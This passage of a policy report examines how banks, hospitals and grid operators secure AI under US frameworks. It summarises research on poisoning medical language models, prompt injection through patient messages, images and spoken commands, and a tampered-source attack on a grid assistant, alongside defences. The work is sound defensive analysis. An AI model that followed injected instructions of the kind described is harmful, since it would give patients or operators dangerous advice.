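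A bank that moves from the Initial stage to Minimal, perhaps by giving its staff a tool for summarising meetings, goes from 21 objectives to 126. If each took half a working day, one person would need about three months, and more than four at the Evolving stage. FTI Consulting calls implementation "a heavy lift" that involves legal, technology, human resources and the board. A national bank can divide this work among departments, but at a community bank the same few people may also install security updates, so a month spent documenting a low-risk tool could leave the bank less secure. Josh Magri says in Treasury's announcement that the framework suits both community and multinational banks, but he heads the Cyber Risk Institute, which co-wrote it.

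The framework could also lead banks to favor documents over security. Govern, which consists largely of policies and processes, has 81 objectives, while Measure, which covers most of the testing, has 59. Govern's share is not unusual, since the CSF's own Govern function accounts for 29% of its outcomes, and some Govern objectives, such as the inventory, are essential to security. But an acceptable-use policy, which a bank can write in an afternoon, is much easier to produce than a red-team exercise, which requires people with rare skills.

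Suppliers have an incentive to say that they already meet the framework. Ripple Treasury's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF)* maps the software vendor's own product controls to the framework and states that they were in place before the framework existed. That may be true, and the mapping could save a customer time. But a bank would learn more from the results of the vendor's last attack test, including the attacks that worked, than from a table that marks every requirement as met.

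## Hospitals and medical devices

Bank examiners can ask about any AI system a bank runs, but no federal regulator examines a hospital's AI in this way. Instead, HHS enforces security rules for patient data, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Some widely used AI tools are not medical devices, and the patient data rules do not cover whether a tool's output is correct. The health industry has written its own guides to fill part of this gap.

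### Patient data under HIPAA

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds hospitals, health insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. The CSF takes a similar approach, but HHS can investigate and fine a hospital that neglects this HIPAA requirement. The message assistant from the earlier example belongs in the analysis because it reads patients' records. HIPAA also requires the assistant's vendor to sign a business associate agreement (BAA).

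Public Law 116-321, signed in January 2021, gives hospitals a legal reason to use the CSF. When HHS sets a fine, conducts an audit or negotiates a settlement, it must consider whether the organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. These include NIST's cybersecurity guidelines and the practices that HHS publishes with the health industry. An organisation that had them in place may receive a smaller fine or a shorter audit, but not immunity. HHS cannot increase an organisation's fine for lacking them.

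The hospital has to show that it carried out the practices, so dated access reviews would count for more than a copy of its Target Profile. But the law does not mention AI, so a hospital could probably earn credit for its CSF programme without ever having assessed its AI tools.

HHS proposed a rewrite of the Security Rule in January 2025. The current rule labels some safeguards "addressable", which lets a hospital choose an alternative if it documents why the safeguard would be unreasonable. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the rewrite would end the distinction between addressable and required safeguards and make organisations keep an inventory of their technology. An inventory would help with AI in particular, because hospitals often do not know which of their products contain AI.

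HHS had aimed to finish rewriting the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. It has since reclassified the work as a "long-term action" and projects a final rule in July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thinks the proposal may still go ahead in some form, and Clark Hill suggests HHS may be considering a narrower version.

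The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. This would let the rule keep up with new advice, but a hospital could not be sure which advice HHS would hold it to.

HHS updated the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that patients will get their records faster. The update does not change the status of the Security Rule rewrite.

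### Security evidence before a device goes on sale

The FDA's powers over device security come mainly from Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it has processes for keeping the device secure, and list the software components. The FDA reviews this evidence before the device goes on sale and can reject the device, whereas a hospital using the CSF assesses itself.

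Three FDA guidance documents explain what reviewers expect:

- The guidance on cybersecurity in device applications, which the FDA revised in June 2025 to cover Section 524B, describes the evidence that manufacturers should submit.
- The guidance on AI-enabled devices, which the FDA issued as a draft in January 2025, includes data poisoning and evasion among the threats to consider.
- The guidance on planned changes, which the FDA finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for updates to a model.

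A manufacturer may want to retrain its AI scan reader every few months, and submitting a new application to the FDA each time would be slow. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) advises hospitals to ask whether such a plan exists and what it allows. Hospitals should also ask how the manufacturer checks new training data, since each round of training gives attackers another opportunity to poison it.

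The FDA's public list includes more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, according to the same guide. Section 524B does not apply to devices authorised before it took effect in March 2023. Hospitals often keep equipment for a decade or more, so an older scanner still in use may never have gone through this review.

### Tools that neither regime fully covers

Many doctors now use documentation assistants, which listen to an appointment and draft the medical note. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) lists these "ambient listening" products among those the FDA does not regulate. HIPAA protects the recording and the note.

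An AI note-taking assistant might omit a penicillin allergy that a patient mentioned. This error involves no data theft. It also falls outside the HIPAA Security Rule's definition of integrity, which covers only unauthorised alteration or destruction, because an authorised tool wrote the note while working normally. The hospital could therefore comply with the whole rule and still have a dangerous record. No FDA reviewer has tested the product, so the main protection is the doctor who reads and signs the note, and who may be tired.

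An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In its third-party guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns of "injection attacks via spoken commands", in which someone in the room says words that the assistant treats as instructions. HIPAA's risk analysis ought to cover this, since changing a record this way is an unauthorized alteration. But the hospital would have to think of the attack on its own, and nobody would check its analysis before the product went into use.

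A product can also move from one category to another. A documentation assistant that starts to suggest diagnoses might become a medical device, depending on how the vendor intends doctors to use the suggestions. Vendors can turn on such features through an automatic update, so no new purchase prompts a review. In its governance guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals also inventory AI that arrives this way. The regimes are easy to confuse. The guide itself places Section 524B under HIPAA on one page, though it later correctly describes the section as a law on devices.

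Two other federal bodies have partial authority, but neither tests whether a documentation assistant resists manipulation. The federal health IT office has required some transparency about decision-support tools in electronic records, although HHS has proposed removing part of that requirement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product.

### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guides

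The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of healthcare organisations that advises the government. Its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. In 2023 the council and HHS published a guide to applying the CSF in healthcare, which Sternberg (2023) describes as a roadmap for assessing current practices and finding gaps.

The council bases its third-party AI guide on the AI RMF and *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices* (HICP), a set of safeguards it wrote with HHS. HICP aligns its safeguards with the CSF, so some of the CSF's content enters the guide indirectly. The guide also includes a sample contract clause that lists the CSF as one of several frameworks a vendor might follow. The council's AI governance guide includes the AI RMF and two catalogues of attacks on AI in its list of standards, but not the CSF.

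HICP and the CSF both count as recognised security practices under the 2021 law, but the law does not mention the AI RMF. A hospital that follows the new guides and wants credit after a breach should therefore record which of its safeguards come from HICP or the CSF.

The third-party guide divides the life of a purchased AI product into seven phases. Six of them correspond fairly well to CSF outcomes.

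| Phase | What the hospital does | Closest CSF outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Decides whether it needs AI for the task, and rates the possible harm | None directly |
| 1. Vendor evaluation | Questions the vendor about training data, defences and suppliers | GV.SC-06, due diligence before a contract |
| 2. Contract | Negotiates rights over data, updates and incidents | GV.SC-05, security requirements in contracts |
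| 3. Implementation | Models the threats, attacks a test copy and trains staff | ID.IM-02, improvements from security tests |
| 4. Monitoring | Tracks accuracy, attacks and the effects of updates | GV.SC-07, supplier risks during the relationship |
| 5. Incident response | Investigates and recovers together with the vendor | GV.SC-08, suppliers in incident planning |
| 6. End of life | Replaces or retires the product and recovers its data | GV.SC-10, provisions for the end of the relationship |

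Phase 0 is the most useful addition. In this phase, the Health Sector Coordinating Council asks a hospital to write down the problem, consider solutions without AI and state who will check the output. The CSF helps an organisation protect the systems it has chosen to run, but a hospital can avoid every risk of an AI tool by not buying it. For example, a hospital that wants fewer unanswered messages might find that a better form that sends prescription requests straight to the pharmacy solves most of the problem.

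If the hospital still wants AI, it rates the product as Low, Medium, High or Critical. One method gives 0 to 3 points for each of five factors: the harm a wrong answer could do to a patient, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of the data, and risk of bias. Totals of 5 to 8 mean Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 or more Critical.

A documentation assistant might score 2 for harm, 1 for influence, 1 for autonomy, 3 for data and 1 for bias. The autonomy score is low because a doctor signs every note. The total of 8 makes the assistant Medium. If a colleague scored any factor one point higher, it would be High, and the hospital would also need formal evaluation results, a bias assessment, a tested fallback and the full vendor questionnaire.

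The assistant that answers patients without a nurse might score 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 12. But any product whose failure could cause severe harm or death is automatically Critical, and telling a patient the wrong dose could do that.

These ratings measure harm much better than they measure exposure to attack. No factor directly covers who can send input to the product. A tool that reads only the hospital's own laboratory results could score the same as one that reads messages from the public, although the second is far easier to attack. A hospital could add a sixth factor for who can send input.

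The council covers attacks in detail in Phase 3. Before launch, the hospital goes through the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a list of common weaknesses from a software security foundation, and decides which ones apply. It then tests a copy of the product outside the live system. For the message assistant, testers would try to make it reveal another patient's details and check that its account cannot open records it doesn't need. The council also recommends treating everything the model writes as untrusted until a person or a tool has checked it.

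Phase 4 includes a warning that an update may reset security settings to their defaults. The hospital should check those settings, along with accuracy, after every update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council has also planned separate playbooks for AI incidents, according to its *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025).

In Phase 6, the hospital may have to replace a product because a company the hospital has never dealt with retires the AI model behind it. The council recommends comparing the old and new models on the same tasks before switching.

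The council's governance guide, released on 1 June 2026, covers the organisation around these phases: who sits on the AI committee, what is reported to the board, and who can stop a deployment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) describes the guide's scope as cybersecurity, with clinical safety and ethics included only where they overlap with it. ASRS's *ONC Announces New AI-Cybersecurity Governance Framework for Healthcare* reports that the federal health IT office promoted the guide to organisations that HIPAA covers. Both guides are voluntary.

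### Bills of materials and data lineage

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) tells the hospital what is inside a product. For High and Critical systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that it list:

- the underlying models, with their versions and providers;
- a summary of where the data for fine-tuning came from;
- software libraries and outside services;
- where the model runs, and which other companies process the data;
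- known limitations and ways the product fails.

If researchers find a serious weakness in a widely used language model, a hospital with AIBOMs can search for that model and find that its documentation assistant, billing tool and message assistant all depend on it. Without AIBOMs, the hospital has to write to every vendor and wait for replies. It could also use the same search to see how many services would stop if the model's provider had an outage.

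Data lineage is a record of where data came from and how it changed on its way to the model's output. Only the vendor can keep this record for training data, but the hospital can keep its own for the data the product uses in operation. If the message assistant includes the wrong dose in a message to a patient, the hospital's record should show which documents the assistant retrieved, so staff can check whether one of them contained the error.

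Neither document proves that a model is safe. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) could accurately list a large collection of web pages as training data even if a few of those pages are malicious. It can help identify affected models after someone finds the problem, but it does not detect the problem itself.

Vendors may also refuse to provide one. The council tells hospitals to decide how detailed a summary must be when a vendor calls its data proprietary. In the third-party guide, it accepts "equivalent documentation". These concessions are realistic, but they let a vendor meet the request with only general information.

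### Contract terms a small hospital could get

The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides sample contract clauses on 17 subjects but acknowledges that some vendors offer one-sided terms or refuse to sign a hospital's business associate agreement (BAA). A large hospital group can reject such a vendor, but a rural hospital with one lawyer on retainer will probably have to accept weaker terms.

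| Subject | The council's sample term | What a small hospital might realistically get |
|---|---|---|
| Training on patient data | None without written consent | The same term, since many vendors can deliver the service without it |
| Updates | 30 days' notice, with a right to delay or reject | Notice, but no veto over a model that many customers share |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, otherwise 24 | Notice within a few days |
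| Audits | Inspection on 30 days' notice | A copy of the vendor's latest independent audit |
| End of contract | Data back within 30 days and up to 40 hours of help | Data back in a usable format |

The two guides differ on deadlines for reporting incidents. The governance guide would allow up to 72 hours for a security breach or a compromised model. That is still much shorter than HIPAA's outer limit, which gives a business associate 60 days to report a breach of patient data. A hospital that cannot get a two-hour deadline should still negotiate for one shorter than 60 days, because a compromised assistant could answer thousands of messages in that time.

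A small hospital should probably focus on getting four things from a vendor: a signed business associate agreement (BAA), a ban on training with the hospital's data, prompt notice of incidents and model changes, and the name of the underlying model. It could also buy through a purchasing group or reuse terms that a larger hospital has negotiated with the same vendor.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council makes some allowances for small hospitals. A hospital with fewer than 200 beds can give AI oversight to an existing committee, and it can rely on a vendor's independent test reports with a few tests of its own. But in its governance guide, the council also says hospitals should not use high-risk systems until they reach level 4 of 5 on a maturity scale. Few small hospitals are likely to reach that level soon, so if they took the rule literally, they would have to do without tools that could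 help them most where specialists are scarce. A better rule for them might consider how well the hospital can supervise the specific product it wants to use.

### Attacks on medical models

Public evidence of deliberate attacks on AI in hospitals is scarce. The best evidence of the danger comes from experiments.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on a large public collection of training text. They replaced a small part of the text with medical misinformation, then compared the answers of language models trained on the altered and original versions. Replacing 0.001% of the text made a model more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests developers use to evaluate medical models.

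The second result is more troubling for a hospital. Under CSF outcomes GV.SC-06 or ID.RA-09, it would assess the model before buying it, and the vendor would probably offer scores on these same tests. The hospital could record both outcomes as achieved and still install a poisoned model, because the usual evidence would have misled it.

The researchers did find a defence. Checking the models' outputs against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, though the reported scores imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A hospital could treat such a filter as part of DE.CM-09, which covers monitoring software and its data, although nothing in that outcome would lead it to this method.

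The experiment shows that a tiny amount of bad text can be enough, but its models were much smaller than commercial ones, and developers now filter their data and train models further before release. How often this happens in commercial products is unknown.

Attackers can use prompt injection without access to training data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models. Half of the conversations contained inserted instructions that pushed the model towards an unsafe recommendation. The models complied in 102 of these 108 cases (94%). Where the recommendation could do extreme harm, such as taking a drug known to cause birth defects, they complied in 33 of 36 cases.

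These were small, inexpensive models, and newer ones may resist injection better. The researchers also controlled the conversation, which might be harder for an outside attacker. But a vendor may well choose a small model to keep prices down, so a hospital should ask for injection tests on the exact version it is buying.

Images can carry instructions too. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025, *Nature Communications*) reports 594 attempted attacks on four general-purpose models that interpret pictures. The attacks added text to medical images, in some cases so faintly that a person would be unlikely to notice it. All four models were susceptible, and the attacks could make them overlook a visible tumour. The result matters for hospitals that give scans to a general-purpose assistant, but none of the four models was an FDA-authorised scan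 reader, and a conventional image classifier does not follow written instructions.

The CSF does more to limit the consequences of prompt injection than to prevent it. Least privilege (PR.AA-05) would stop a manipulated assistant from opening other patients' records or changing a prescription, but not from giving its current patient bad advice, because giving advice is its job. PR.DS-10, which covers data in use, gives the hospital no dependable way to prevent this either. The hospital could limit the harm by sending questions about doses to a nurse instead of the assistant.

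### Wrong answers and outages

Hospitals already prepare for system outages. When the electronic records go down, everyone can see it, and staff switch to paper. If a system keeps running but gives wrong answers, nobody responds, because the failure isn't visible.

Suppose the message assistant answers 200 patients a day. If it fails for two days, 400 replies are late, and the hospital knows which ones. If someone manipulates it so that one reply in 100 is dangerous, and the hospital notices after 90 days, about 180 patients will have received dangerous advice. Staff would have to search 18,000 replies to find them, and some of those patients would already have acted on the advice.

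An outage can be worse than a wrong answer. A ransomware attack that closes an emergency department can delay urgent treatment for strokes. Which is worse depends on what the system does, how long an error would go unnoticed and how well staff can work without the system. For an assistant that drafts letters or answers routine questions, a wrong answer is usually the greater danger, because the hospital can manage for a while without it.

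For such tools, detecting dangerous replies deserves more effort than uptime. A contract that promises 99.9% availability does not protect patients from a wrong dose. The hospital would gain more from having a clinician read a random sample of replies every day. A clinician who reads 20 of the 200 daily replies, and recognises the dangerous ones, will find one about every five days on average. That is much sooner than 90 days, though the sample would still miss most of the affected patients.

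The hospital also has to be willing to switch the tool off. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends having a way to stop each AI system quickly and a manual procedure that staff test at least once a year. It warns of "skill atrophy", where people who have relied on a tool for years can no longer do the work themselves. A hospital that cannot manage without its assistant will be tempted to leave it running while staff investigate a suspicious reply.

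The council also puts patient safety first when clinical benefit and security conflict, and it calls an unmitigated security risk that could endanger patients "disqualifying regardless of clinical benefit". Taken strictly, this could rule out almost any language model that reads text from outside, since some risk of prompt injection always remains. The council softens the rule by recommending that hospitals weigh benefit against risk, taking other safeguards into account, which is a more workable standard. A documentation assistant with some remaining risk may still be safer than an exhausted doctor writing notes from memory, provided the doctor has time to read the assistant's notes.

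## The electric grid

Electricity supply has to match demand every second, so a grid operator has less room than a hospital to stop and investigate an AI system it distrusts. A hospital can switch off its message assistant and let nurses write the replies. Large US power companies also face much more detailed security rules than hospitals do. Nearly all of those rules were drafted before generative AI became common, and as Energy Central noted in February 2026, they neither endorse nor prohibit it.

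### Computers that control equipment

Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. An attacker who takes over an office computer can steal or destroy data, but one who takes over a substation controller can cut off a town's power or re-energise a line while people are working on it. Engineers therefore put physical safety and continuous operation ahead of keeping data secret. A security team would normally disconnect an infected laptop at once, but disconnecting the controller of a running turbine could shut down the plant.

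Utilities often keep this equipment for decades and may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. Many older devices lack the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. AI may also be too slow. A protective relay has a fraction of a second to disconnect a faulty line, so it cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

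Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue Model, which has sensors and motors at Level 0, local controllers at Level 1, control-room systems at Levels 2 and 3, and business networks at Levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive models mainly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. Some newer controllers already run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers demand forecasting and tools that recommend actions to operators in real time. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

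### Which systems the mandatory standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a standard, US companies within its scope must comply, and they risk fines if they don't. Under CIP-002, each company works out which of its computer systems the other standards cover:

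1. It identifies equipment that belongs to the bulk electric system (BES), the high-voltage part of the grid. For conventional power stations, the threshold is a connection at 100 kilovolts or more and a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes for one generator or 75 for a plant, as Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* explains. (A megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt.) Most local distribution lines fall outside.
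2. It asks whether the failure or misuse of a computer system could harm that equipment within 15 minutes. If so, the system is a "BES Cyber System".
3. It rates the system's impact as high, medium or low. The largest control centres rate high. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid rates at least medium.

Most of the detailed requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems. In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11 to strengthen protection for low-impact systems (final rule, Federal Register, 2026).

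The CIP standards and the CSF cover many of the same subjects, and CIP-004 on access, CIP-010 on changes to systems and CIP-013 on suppliers have clear counterparts in PR.AA-05, PR.PS-01 and the CSF's supply-chain outcomes. But a company cannot simply accept a risk under CIP, as it can under the CSF. The CSF can still help a utility with systems that CIP leaves out, such as billing and most local distribution. On 1 December 2026 the Department of Energy published a voluntary cloud security profile that follows CSF 2.0. The profile mentions the CIP standards once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, so utilities will have to work out for themselves how the two correspond.

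States regulate most local electricity distribution. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities rely more on AI.

### How three AI systems would be classified

No CIP standard has a category for AI, so a company has to classify each system by what it can do to the grid.

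| AI system | Likely treatment under CIP | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand for staff to review | Probably not a BES Cyber System, since a bad forecast takes hours to cause harm | Sending a new forecast straight to the dispatch system every five minutes |
| A cloud-hosted assistant that answers questions about manuals | Not a BES Cyber System, but access rules apply if it can read sensitive information about one | Permission to monitor or control equipment |
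| An agent that can start generators or open breakers | A BES Cyber System, or part of one, rated by what it controls | Control over more sites, which could raise the rating |

The forecasting model is the least certain case. The rules might not apply if it is used as a planning tool, but might apply if its forecasts feed automatic dispatch. A backup forecast would not necessarily exempt the model, because companies must ignore redundancy when they apply the 15-minute test.

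The agent would be covered, but the company might rate it too low. FERC staff found a similar mistake in their 2026 audits. In two arrangements, a parent company or contractor controlled power stations for several operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems low impact, although together the stations met the criteria for medium. AI did not cause these errors, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* acknowledges, but an agent that runs many small solar and battery sites could produce the same result. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) also lists a lesson from the previous year about counting small, scattered energy sources when rating a control centre.

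FERC staff also found AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. Ampyx Cyber reports that companies generally had these tools under control but managed the tools' access in different ways. The staff connected the tools to three requirements of CIP-004, which cover authorising access, revoking it, and access to sensitive system information. NERC wrote that standard with employees and contractors in mind, and companies have to train them, check their backgrounds and remove their access when they leave. An AI tool can't undergo a background check and has no departure date to trigger the removal of its access, so the company needs to name a person responsible for its account and decide what event will close it.

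### Rules that expect software to stay the same

Under CIP-010, a company records a baseline for each covered system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It has to authorise changes to the baseline and check their effect on security. This works well for a program that changes only when someone installs a new version.

As with a bank's chatbot, a vendor can replace the model behind a utility's assistant without triggering a review. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that such an update can leave the baseline unchanged. The October article suggests seven kinds of change that should reopen an earlier approval, including a new model version, wider permissions, a new data connection, and the removal of a human approval step. Ampyx sells compliance services and FERC has not adopted its list, but a utility could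 add the list to its existing procedure without waiting for a new standard.

The standards also assume that a company can inspect the machines that run a covered system, but a cloud provider may move the work between shared machines that the company never sees. According to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, FERC staff wrote that companies are unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance for BES Cyber Systems in the cloud. A utility that wanted a cloud-hosted model to control generators would therefore have a serious compliance problem, even if the provider's security were better than its own.

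Updating the standards is slow. Virtualisation, which lets several simulated computers share one physical machine, was already routine in corporate data centres in the 2000s, but FERC approved new standards for it only in March 2026 (MRO, 2026). NERC names regulatory standards among the obstacles to utilities adopting new technology. The delay has some value because it keeps fast-changing software away from breakers, but it also holds back AI tools that could detect intruders or failing equipment.

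### The December 2025 principles

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and meant for owners of all kinds of infrastructure. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. The second principle starts with the question of whether an established technology would do the job, as does the health industry's guide to buying AI. In a worked example about maintenance, a company limits the AI system's data to 80% of its network bandwidth so that it cannot crowd out the signals that run the plant.

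Several recommendations are specific enough for an engineer to use:

- **Send data out of the OT network instead of letting AI in.** In a "push-based" design, the plant sends copies of its readings to the model. The model has no standing connection back, so an attacker who takes it over has no direct route to the controllers.
- **Keep language models away from safety decisions.** CISA writes that they "almost certainly should not" make them, because they can invent plausible but false information.
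- **Keep a person in the loop** wherever AI would actively control equipment.
- **Provide a way back.** Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
- **Make vendors disclose AI features.** Operators should be able to turn them off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

The push-based design is probably the most valuable of these safeguards because its protection does not depend on the model behaving correctly. It would suit the demand forecast and the assistant, but it cannot suit an agent meant to operate equipment. The remaining safeguards for that agent are human oversight and the ability to revert.

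The agencies also warn that utility staff can lose their manual skills, as hospital staff can, and that a model's false alarms can distract operators from real ones. They recommend training people to check the model against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading. Utilities have to decide how often to hold that training and how to tell whether it has worked.

### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

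NIST announced its own project in April 2026 for sectors that include energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In the concept note, Sheh and Stanley list requirements that are stricter for AI in infrastructure than in most other uses. They do not define these requirements, but the terms have fairly settled meanings in engineering.

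| Demand | What it would mean on the grid | Closest CSF outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic behaviour | The same readings always produce the same output | None |
| Graceful degradation | When some sensors fail, the system does less or becomes less precise, and tells the operator | PR.IR-03, resilience in normal and adverse situations |
| Fail-safe operation | If the system fails, the equipment ends up in a state that harms nobody | PR.IR-03 |
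| Adversarial robustness | Manipulated inputs do not produce dangerous outputs | PR.DS-10, on a generous reading |
| Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | The operator has evidence that the system works under the plant's real conditions | ID.IM-02, for security tests only |

PR.IR-03 covers two of the demands, but only in general terms. The equivalent outcome in CSF 1.1 listed "failsafe" as an example of a suitable mechanism, but NIST dropped the example from the outcome in version 2.0. Neither version defines the safe state for a utility, which depends on the equipment. A gas burner should shut off when its controller fails, but a cooling pump should usually keep running.

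Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers, which makes testing harder. Most forecasting models have no such randomness once trained, so they are deterministic. This helps investigators reproduce a failure but doesn't prevent one, because a deterministic model will give the same wrong answer every time an attacker supplies the same false readings. In one of their examples, Sheh and Stanley require the fail-safe controllers in autonomous robots and vehicles to be deterministic, which is easier than making the whole AI system deterministic.

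The reason for using the AI RMF is that NIST designed it to define and promote trustworthiness throughout an AI system's life. It fits the grid well because most requirements for trustworthiness matter even when nobody is attacking, such as when an unusual heatwave tests a forecast. However, a power company may end up consulting the CIP standards, the CSF, CISA's principles and an AI RMF profile about one model. NIST intends the profile to reconcile definitions and refer to existing guidance, which could help with terms as basic as "safety". CISA always uses the word to mean protection from physical harm, while AI developers often use it to cover offensive or misleading text as well.

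The concept note gives no timetable, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so for now a utility has a list of demands but no method for meeting them. NIST has invited people to join a community of interest and contribute examples, existing standards and "points of pain".

### A forecast made from false temperatures

Much of the protection can come from outside the model. Suppose a grid operator uses a model to forecast demand three hours ahead, so that it can start enough power stations. On a hot afternoon, the true demand will be 10,000 megawatts. An attacker who controls the data link from the weather stations makes every reading 8 degrees too low. Each degree accounts for about 150 megawatts of air conditioning, so the model forecasts only 8,800 megawatts. The operator schedules that amount plus a reserve of 700 megawatts, and will be 500 megawatts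 short.

| Safeguard | Where it is | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Training on faulty and altered readings | Inside the model | Helps if a few stations are wrong, but here they all agree |
| Warning when conditions differ from those tested | Inside the model | No warning, because the false readings describe an ordinary mild day |
| Comparison with an independent weather service | Before the model | Detects the attack, unless the attacker controls both sources |
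| Limit on how far the forecast may depart from a simpler one | After the model | Rejects the forecast |
| Operators who compare actual demand with the forecast | Control room | Notice the gap as it opens and call on fast-starting power stations |
| Relays that disconnect some customers when the grid's frequency drops too far | Substations | Prevent a wider collapse, at the price of a local blackout |

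To apply the limit, the operator also uses a crude forecast of 9,900 megawatts, based on yesterday's demand. It rejects any model forecast more than 5% below that figure and uses the crude forecast instead. With the reserve, it then has 10,600 megawatts available, and the attack fails.

A careful attacker who knew about the limit would lower the temperatures by less. The lowest forecast the operator would accept is 9,405 megawatts, 595 below the true demand, and the 700-megawatt reserve would cover the difference. The limit therefore keeps the error small enough for the grid to absorb, although the attacker can still mislead the model. The protection is incomplete because the reserve exists mainly for breakdowns. If a 300-megawatt generator failed during the attack, the operator would be 195 megawatts short.

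The fallback works only because it does not use data from the weather stations. A conventional formula given the same false temperatures would also forecast too little, so the two forecasts would agree. A utility should therefore check whether it has a backup and which data that backup depends on.

The limit would also make the operator throw out some correct forecasts just when the model is most useful, such as when a storm ends a heatwave and demand falls by more than 5% in a day. Scheduling too much generation mostly wastes money, but scheduling too little can cause a blackout, so the operator could reasonably apply a stricter limit to low forecasts than to high ones, and let staff override it after checking the weather outside.

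A team working from the CSF might arrive at some of these safeguards through PR.IR-03 or DE.CM-09, which covers monitoring software and its data. It would still need a power engineer to choose the 5% limit and the size of the reserve. Much of this engineering is older than AI, since grid operators have always had to cope with bad forecasts and broken sensors. That gives them an advantage over the hospital, which has no comparable safeguard to stop a wrong answer about a dose from reaching the patient.

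### Whether it is enough to keep AI advisory

Many engineers would add the rule that AI should only recommend actions, leaving people to carry them out. This is close to what CISA recommends. A manipulated assistant cannot open a breaker it isn't connected to, so the rule removes the most direct route from a compromised model to damaged equipment. Operators can also check the assistant's advice against other instruments, and the utility can introduce the tool without redesigning its controls.

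Critics doubt that a human operator will be an effective check. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical transmission company whose assistant has no control over any equipment and draws on manuals, incident tickets, network notes and a vendor's advisories. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. An operator who is short of time and flooded with alarms accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which slows the recovery.

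The scenario shows that the advisory approach depends on operators having both the time and some independent means to disagree. It is not evidence of how often such an event would happen, and it includes an operator who makes a mistake under pressure, as operators sometimes do without AI. If the model recommends opening a particular breaker, the operator can check the network diagram. The three-hour forecast is harder to check. Staff formally decide how many power stations to start, but they cannot know the afternoon's demand by instinct, and if the model has been right for two years they will probably use its number.

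Thapa and colleagues favour "bounded deployment", which combines human approval with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and a way to reverse changes. Like a hospital, a utility could also test its staff by planting unsafe recommendations from the assistant in the emergencies that operators already rehearse on simulators. If the operators accepted most of them, the utility would have to treat the assistant as though it controlled the equipment directly.

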